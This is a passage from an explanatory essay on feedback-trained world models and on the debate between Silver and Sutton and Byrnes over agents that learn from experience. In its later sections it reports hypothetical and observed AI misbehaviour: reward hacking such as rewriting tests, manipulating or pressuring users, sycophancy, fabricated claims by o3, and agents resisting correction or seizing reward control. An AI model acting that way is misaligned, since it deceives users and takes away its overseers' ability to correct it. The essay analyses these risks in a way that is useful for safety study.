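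### Asking which clip is more realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose changing the question. People may not know how to drive a racing car or fold a shirt, but they know that objects don't pass through walls. The person therefore chooses the clip that looks more realistic, and the answer trains the world model directly. For a clip $\sigma$ of $H$ steps, let

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

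where $\hat T$ is the probability that the world model gives to the next state. This number takes the place of the total reward in the usual formula:

$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\text{logistic}\left(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1)\right)$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the answers. Contrastive preference learning has almost the same loss, but with a policy's probabilities for actions in place of a world model's probabilities for their results.

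For example, when an agent pushes against a wall, the world model might give a 60% chance to passing through, 30% to staying put and 10% to everything else. The predicted probability that a person finds staying put more realistic than passing through is $0.3/(0.3+0.6)$, or 33%. If the person chooses staying put, training raises its score and lowers the score for passing through. The answer provides no information about the other 10%.

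Comparisons are therefore an inefficient way to learn how a world works. One observed move in a five-by-five sliding puzzle shows the correct contents of all 25 squares, while a comparison shows only which of two predictions is closer to the truth. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that a world model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. The figure is approximate because, after a million comparisons, the error was about the same in two of their four games and lower in the other two. At four seconds per answer, a million comparisons would take a person about 1,100 hours.

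Repairing an existing world model is more practical. RENEW trains three copies of the model and measures how much their predictions differ in each situation. It collects more comparisons for situations where the predictions differ widely, retrains the copies on those comparisons and measures the differences again. The table shows the percentage of moves in a maze that the world model predicted correctly before and after 1,600 comparisons.

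| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A person could answer 1,600 questions in under two hours. If errors are independent, these figures imply that the chance of every prediction being right over ten moves in the 10 × 10 maze is 27% before the repair, 49% with evenly spread questions and 75% with RENEW. But the errors affect which moves a planner picks, so its plans could be less reliable than this. RENEW's lead also shrinks in larger mazes, where the same number of questions is spread over more positions.

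In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread questions made the world model worse, while RENEW improved it. On two simple physics tasks, however, evenly spread questions worked better than RENEW when each query offered two candidate outcomes. In those tasks, disagreement among the world models was a weaker guide to where they were wrong.

An oracle, rather than a person, answered all of these questions. It measured which prediction was closer to the true next state, so it could rank two impossible outcomes that a person would reject equally. The environments were small grids and simple control problems, and each clip lasted one step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only prediction errors and disagreement, and did not test whether a planning agent stopped exploiting the repaired model.

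Questions about realism also can't easily measure how often something happens. If a car skids on a wet bend once in 20 times, both skidding and holding the road are realistic. A person comparing the two would call them a tie, and a world model that learned from the tie would predict a skid half the time. RENEW discards ties by default, which avoids this error but leaves the true frequency unknown.

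### World models that make the comparisons

A world model can also replace the human annotator. *NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a vision-language-action model without any human comparisons. The robot policy proposes several short movements for the same situation. For each movement, the world model predicts a compressed version of the image that would follow, and the program measures its distance from an image of the goal. In each pair of movements, the program labels the one with the smaller distance as preferred.

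The policy then trains on these pairs with a form of DPO. Because NORA-1.5 uses flow matching, the loss compares how accurately the policy and its reference model reconstruct each movement from noise, rather than the probabilities they assign to it.

The world model had been trained on little data from the relevant robots, and its predictions were noisy, so Hung and colleagues added a second score, the distance between a proposed movement and the one in a human demonstration. The table gives average success rates for different ways of making the pairs. A *subgoal* is an image from a few steps later in the demonstration.

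| Basis of the preference pairs | Simulation, matched to real images | Simulation, varied scenes | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 77.9% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| World model, final goal | 76.4% | 72.5% | not reported |
| World model, subgoal | 78.7% | 72.2% | not reported |
| Demonstrated movement | 81.2% | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| Final goal and demonstrated movement | 82.8% | 71.9% | 61.5% |
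| Subgoal and demonstrated movement | 79.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

In the matched simulation, the world model's evaluations of the final goal made the policy slightly worse when used alone. The drop was largest in a task where the robot has to move one object near another without hitting obstacles, and an image of the goal does not show what the robot should avoid on the way. On the real arm, with 130 trials per method, the world model helped considerably, but only together with the demonstrations and mostly when it evaluated the near future. That version of the policy produced actions by a different method, which worked better with little robot data.

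*WISE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses imagination to improve a pretrained robot policy, and limits how much of it the policy relies on. A small network detects when the robot is about to interact with an object. The policy then proposes several movements, the world model generates a short imagined continuation of each, and a reward model scores the continuations for progress and completion. Every continuation is generated twice, and the whole group is discarded if the two rankings disagree too much. Training makes the better first movements more likely and the worse ones less likely, without ever treating an imagined state as one the robot actually reached.

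The average success rate of one policy rose from 49.7% to 59.5% across five simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading a needle-like part. In a test on three of these tasks, imagining at selected moments led to 68.3% success, 7.9 percentage points more than imagining at every opportunity. It used about a fifth as many imagined situations, and the extra ones evidently added more noise than information.

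### Whether the two kinds of error compound

An agent that plans with a learned reward inside a learned world can be wrong about both. Let $s_t$ be the states that a plan really leads to and $\hat s_t$ the predicted ones. Leaving out discounting and the cost of actions, the plan's predicted return exceeds its true return by

$$\sum_t\left[\hat r(\hat s_t)-r(\hat s_t)\right]+\sum_t\left[r(\hat s_t)-r(s_t)\right]$$

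The first sum is the reward model's error on the imagined states. The second is the true reward that the agent imagines but does not get, because the world model is wrong. For any fixed plan, the two add up and may cancel. But a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it favours plans in which both are positive.

They can also make each other worse. A faulty prediction may show something no person has judged, such as a car half merged with a barrier, and the reward model's score for it could be almost anything. This is a good reason to have people judge imagined clips, as in ReQueST and DROPJ, because the reward model then trains on the same kind of blurred and distorted states it will later score.

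DROPJ provides some evidence that this works. Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings for the world model from 600 drives to 25 and repeated the rest of the procedure. The new model could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with safety reasons drove only slightly worse, while the car trained without them declined more. With 10 drives, both failed. The reward model was more sensitive to changes in colour. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both did a lot, probably because the model had learned to recognise them by colour.

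Rahtz and colleagues found similar resilience when they removed every recording of a fall and collected new feedback. The world model's training data then contained no examples of an agent going over the edge, but the planning agent was about as safe as before. People had marked states near the edge as bad, so the agent stayed away from the region where the predictions would have failed.

These results suggest that errors need not compound when the reward keeps the agent where the world model is accurate. The results from NORA-1.5 and WISE suggest that trusting longer predictions is dangerous. None of the experiments varied the quality of the reward model and the world model separately, so they can't show whether the combined loss is larger than the sum of the losses from each model alone.

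Correcting both the reward model and the world model requires asking annotators two questions: which clip is better, and which is more realistic. An annotator could answer both after watching a pair once. In DROPJ, both annotators skipped the same 172 of 600 pairs, some because the world model had produced something impossible. The pairs with impossible clips were useless for learning the reward, but they are the ones RENEW would need.

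## Agents that learn mainly from experience

An agent that plans with a world model learns from experience what its actions will lead to, but in most experiments so far, people still decided how good the result was. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want the reward to come from experience too. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human data are approaching a limit, because developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data that could still improve a strong system, and that data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round reportedly raised about a billion dollars (*Era of Experience*, 2026).

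### Streams, grounded rewards and adjustable goals

A chat assistant mostly deals with short episodes and carries little over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continually from a single *stream* of observations and actions lasting months or years. To reach a distant goal, such an agent could take steps that bring no immediate benefit or even cause a temporary loss. It would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation, and plan with a world model that it keeps correcting.

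The agent's reward would be *grounded*, meaning that a program computes it from measured consequences. A language tutor could earn reward from the student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials from measured tensile strength. People can also provide grounded rewards. A user who says that a cake tasted good or that a headache has gone is reporting a consequence of the agent's advice.

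A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user. They describe it only in words, but it could look like this:

$$r_t=f_\phi(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measurements at time $t$, $u_t$ for the user's interactions with the agent, and $\phi$ for the network's weights. Learning then happens on two levels. The policy $\pi_\phi$ maximises the sum of these rewards, while a slower process adjusts $\phi$ to improve the user's feedback $F$:

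$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\pi_\phi)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t f_\phi(x_t,u_t)\right]$$

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's reactions keep changing the reward, unlike in LeCun's design, where engineers permanently fix the basic cost functions. Silver and Sutton hope this will let a small amount of human data support a large amount of learning without people.

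The network $f_\phi$ is still a reward model fitted to human feedback. Unlike the Atari reward models, it receives measurements of what happened in the world, and its feedback comes from someone who has lived with the results. But it can be wrong in the same ways, and it has far fewer answers to learn from.

### Judging an action before its results are known

Silver and Sutton object to current training mainly because it relies on *prejudgement*. An expert rates an agent's answer, or picks the best of several, without finding out what happens when somebody acts on it. Silver and Sutton argue that this usually limits how well the agent can perform, because it can't discover strategies that the rater underrates.

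Suppose a physiotherapist rates two exercise programmes for back pain. She gives a familiar one 6 out of 10 and an unusual one 4, but patients who try both for eight weeks get more relief from the unusual one. An agent trained on her ratings will recommend the familiar programme. Collecting more of her ratings won't change this if she never hears from the patients, but training the agent on the patients' own reports would.

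The Atari annotators compared clips of what the agent had already done, and the result was often visible in the clip. The people judging the backflip could likewise recognise a good one, even if the robot did it in a way they hadn't thought of. When people judge finished results, what the agent can learn is limited by what they can recognise, which is often well beyond what they can do or invent.

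A short clip can end before the result is known. For example, a glass placed on a shelf may fall off a minute later. A rater who approves of such a clip is prejudging the result. Raters also make predictions of their own accord when they give credit for apparent progress. That credit helped in Enduro, where measurable success was rare at first, but left the agent stuck in Montezuma's Revenge. Prejudgement can therefore help an agent start learning when measurable success is rare, but it becomes a problem once the agent could find something better than the rater expects.

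### A health agent with twelve ratings a year

Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices. Suppose it makes ten suggestions a day about sleep, food and exercise. It receives a daily reward computed from the previous night's sleep and the user's resting heart rate, and the user rates it from one to five at the end of each month.

That makes 3,650 suggestions and 730 measurements a year, but only 12 ratings, so each rating covers about 304 suggestions. If one suggestion was responsible for a bad month, identifying it would take 8.2 bits of information, and a five-point rating carries at most 2.3. The user would need 567 years to give as many answers as the full Atari schedule of 2018 required.

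Between ratings, the agent tries to maximize its current reward. Suppose the daily reward is a weight times the hours of recorded sleep, minus a tenth of the resting heart rate. The table compares three plans the agent might settle on.

| Plan | Recorded sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward with a sleep weight of 1 | Reward with a sleep weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise and a regular bedtime | 7.5 hours | 62 | 1.3 | −5.45 |
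| Staying in every evening | 9 hours | 64 | 2.6 | −5.50 |
| Running at five in the morning | 6 hours | 59 | 0.1 | −5.30 |

With a weight of 1 on sleep, the agent gets the most reward by persuading the user to stay in every evening. The user misses their friends and gives a low rating, so the program lowers the weight to 0.1. The early runs then score highest, and the user is tired for a month before they can give another rating. No weight on sleep makes the first plan score highest, because it beats staying in only if the weight is below 0.13 and beats the early runs only if the weight is above 0.2.

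A neural network could represent a better reward, such as one that stops rising after eight hours of sleep, and could take the user's complaints as an input. But 12 ratings a year would provide little evidence for choosing that reward over many others.

The ratings also depend on things the agent doesn't affect, such as a deadline at work or a bout of flu. Suppose these give the ratings a standard deviation of one point, and a better plan raises the rating by half a point. If the agent alternates between two plans, it needs about 32 months of each, or more than five years in all, before the difference in average ratings is twice its standard error.

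A rating at the end of the month can come too late to prevent harm. If the agent recommends too much running in the first week, the user may injure a knee long before giving the rating. Other effects take longer than a month to appear. A lower resting heart rate may take several months, so a user who rates the first month is partly guessing whether the plan will work. Grounded feedback was meant to replace this kind of prejudgement.

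The obvious remedy is to ask more often.

| Rating given | Ratings a year | Suggestions per rating | Most information a year | User's time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 304 | 28 bits | 12 minutes |
| Weekly | 52 | 70 | 121 bits | 52 minutes |
| Daily | 365 | 10 | 850 bits | 6 hours |

Daily ratings would narrow down which suggestion caused a problem, and they would take six hours a year, which is less time than most labelling takes. But a day is too short to show whether a training plan works. A person who rates each day separately may prefer the days when the agent let them skip the run.

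A summary would let the user judge a longer period without having to remember it. It could show how sleep, heart rate and evenings out had changed since the previous month. However, if the agent writes the summary, it can earn better ratings by choosing what to include, much as the robot hand earned approval by hiding the gap between its fingers and the object. A separate program should therefore produce the summary from the original measurements.

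A learned value function deals with the delay more directly by predicting the end-of-month rating from the situation so far. If the prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.4 over one week, that week's suggestions immediately get credit for the 0.4. Physical Intelligence's robots similarly use a value function to find the good actions in a long attempt. Silver and Sutton want to revive such methods, which they say RLHF avoided by having human experts supply the values.

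But a value function has to learn from months that users have already rated, and a single user rates only 12 a year. Ten thousand users would rate 120,000, but their data would teach the agent what people like on average, and some users want to be pushed while others want to be left alone. A value function also adds errors that the agent can exploit.

### Byrnes's objection

In the health example, the agent's mistakes are visible and the user can complain. Steven Byrnes worries about agents capable enough to stop the complaint from arriving or having any effect. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn mainly from experience. But he thinks that neither they nor anyone else has a workable plan for giving such agents good goals.

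He first considers rewards based on measurements. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can earn more by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can have the user drugged. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't remove this problem, because the agent can then earn more by manipulating or threatening the user into giving good feedback.

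Being helpful may be a weak agent's best way to win approval. A more capable agent can also win it by flattering the user, hiding its failures or pressuring the user. The reward doesn't distinguish these methods from helpfulness, because it depends only on whether the user approved. Deception is especially effective because a user who has been fooled doesn't know there is anything to correct.

Byrnes also considers the two levels of learning and imagines the slower process choosing weights for a hundred measurements, such as body mass index or company profits, though he admits he is guessing at details that the brief description leaves out. If a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every combination of weights, a good method for choosing among them doesn't help. The health example is a mild version of this problem, since no weight on sleep produced the plan the user wanted.

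Even a good reward function would not fully determine which goals the agent learns. An agent that plans ahead uses its learned value function to choose between plans, and it receives the reward only after it acts. In situations the agent has never met, the value function's estimates can differ from the actual reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their brains would register the drug as highly rewarding, but they don't want to become addicted. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the reward. An artificial agent might similarly avoid experiences that would change its goals, or it might edit its own reward function. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent learns a goal that fits its past rewards but differs from the intended one.

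Byrnes acknowledges that an agent that never stops learning will correct most such errors by itself, because it tries the plan, gets a poor reward and updates its values. The two exceptions he names are actions that can't be undone and situations the agent deliberately avoids. An agent copying itself to another computer would be an example of the first.

Developers usually handle bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail suddenly. An agent that expects its developers to change its goals can plan around that. Its safest plan would be to behave well until they can no longer correct it. Early warning signs might not help much, because developers would train them away and consider the problem solved.

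He doesn't think the same argument applies to today's chatbots, because they learn most of their behaviour from human text. The KL penalty then keeps a model close to what it learned from that text. An agent that gets nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning has no human example to stay close to.

The steps of this argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them. It is well established that feedback rewards whatever gets approval, since the robot hand learned its fake grasp in 2017 without any ability to plan a deception. More recently, a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, points out that this was the first time the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. That alone doesn't prove that the new reward caused the flattery. The update is also an imperfect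 test of Silver and Sutton's idea, because users often rate an answer before they have acted on it.

In both cases, people noticed the problem. The claim that a more capable agent would deliberately prevent correction is a prediction about systems that Byrnes says nobody has built yet. The prediction seems plausible for an agent that can make long plans and knows that its developers may change its reward. The replies to Byrnes are mostly about how soon such an agent could appear and whether developers would learn from earlier agents how to prevent the problem.

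### Whether ordinary debugging will be enough

Silver and Sutton anticipated part of the objection. They write that people also set each other goals and change them when somebody games the system, so a misaligned reward could often be corrected step by step. For example, an agent told to make paperclips could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the slowness of physical experiments to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But they accept that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research is still needed.

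These are reasons to expect correction to work as long as the agent's signals of human distress are accurate, but they don't show what would stop a capable agent from influencing those signals.

Sutton answered Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes replied there. Sutton's wider views suggest that the two also disagree about the aim. According to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 event that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced agents autonomy. Someone who holds that view may not regard an agent with its own goals as a failure. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, reported in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated his case for learning from experience.

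One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a defender of Silver might concede that the alignment problem is real and that the sketch doesn't solve it, but argue that developers will be able to work on it step by step before any AI can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution, though he suspects it does.

Another commenter thought that reward hacking would limit what agents can do. Research agents that learn to write papers that only look right and code that only passes the tests won't become very capable, the commenter argued, so companies will have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes replied with an example in which an agent's owner asks it to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only when the money is in the bank and a waiting period has passed. This feedback is extremely sparse, but it depends on a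 finished outcome and is hard to fake. An agent able to learn from it could become very capable and profitable without sharing any of its owner's values, and the arrangement would work until the agent could seize the button.

Byrnes thought the same button would not work for AI safety research, because experts can be convinced by wrong arguments and there is no bank balance to check. His opponent thought checking a solution was much easier than finding one. Their disagreement reflects the difference between prejudgement and observed outcomes, since some goals have outcomes that eventually become obvious to anyone, while for others people have only their opinion of the work.

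A third exchange was about the order in which an agent learns. An agent that tries to manipulate people while it is still weak will fail and get bad feedback, so it might learn early that manipulation is bad. Byrnes objected that a chess program also learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program finds positions where sacrificing it wins. A learner good enough to run a company would presumably reconsider its early lessons too.

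There was less disagreement about current systems. Byrnes expected ordinary debugging to keep working for models like OpenAI's o3, and called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would soon correct. A commenter agreed about the near term. Others were less confident, and one predicted that developers would fix every case they tested until one they hadn't tested went wrong.

A reader commenting on another of Byrnes's essays, *Sharp left turn discourse*, makes a more general case for optimism. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers can use their experience with each generation of models to correct the next. The commenter makes an exception for AI that improves itself, especially without people involved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers can keep fixing problems as long as a person can read a record of what the system did and tell whether it was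 bad, but that people can't reliably make that judgement about a system smarter than they are. Smooth progress would give developers more time, but it would not help them recognise a bad plan that they don't understand.

### Rewards that the environment checks

Some of the strongest evidence for learning from experience comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton report that it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose 2025 model developed problem-solving strategies when given the right incentives, without being explicitly taught them. According to *DeepMind built an AI that invents*,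 Silver says that reinforcement learning has discovered a learning algorithm better than any that people had designed.

RECAP's gains on physical robots came only partly from experience. People provided many of the labels and corrections, and the robots started from a policy trained on demonstrations.

AlphaProof had a check that is very hard to fool, because a formal proof is either valid or not. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the same point about board games, where the rules leave an agent no way to score without winning. Checks on ordinary software are easier to fool. An agent rewarded for passing a set of tests can replace them with a line that always reports success. Byrnes takes this example from a Google DeepMind paper on MONA, a method that tries to prevent agents from carrying out long plans that people don't understand. He considers MONA too restrictive for the most capable agents,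 because much of their usefulness comes from long plans.

This kind of cheating should matter most on hard problems. Suppose an agent rewrites the tests in one attempt out of 1,000. On an easy problem that it solves honestly in 200 attempts out of 1,000, only 0.5% of its rewards come from cheating. On a hard problem that it solves honestly once in 100,000 attempts, 99% of its rewards do. Training on the hard problem then reinforces cheating far more often than the honest solution, even though the same check worked well on the easy problem.

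Developers can protect the tests from changes, but they have to anticipate loopholes or notice them afterwards. One commenter on Byrnes's post regarded the behaviour of o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025, as a sign of how little reinforcement learning it takes to make reward hacking common. In one example from *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, o3 told a user looking for oatmeal that it had made several phone calls to a café within eight seconds. Another user found that the model's written reasoning included a plan to fabricate an answer. These individual reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs or establish that training on checked answers caused it.

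These checks are also hardest to get where Silver and Sutton most want to use them. A proof checker can assess a proof that no mathematician would have thought of, but no comparable program can check whether a year of health advice was good for someone. The agent has to rely on a heart-rate sensor and 12 ratings, and the user can correct only the mistakes they notice.
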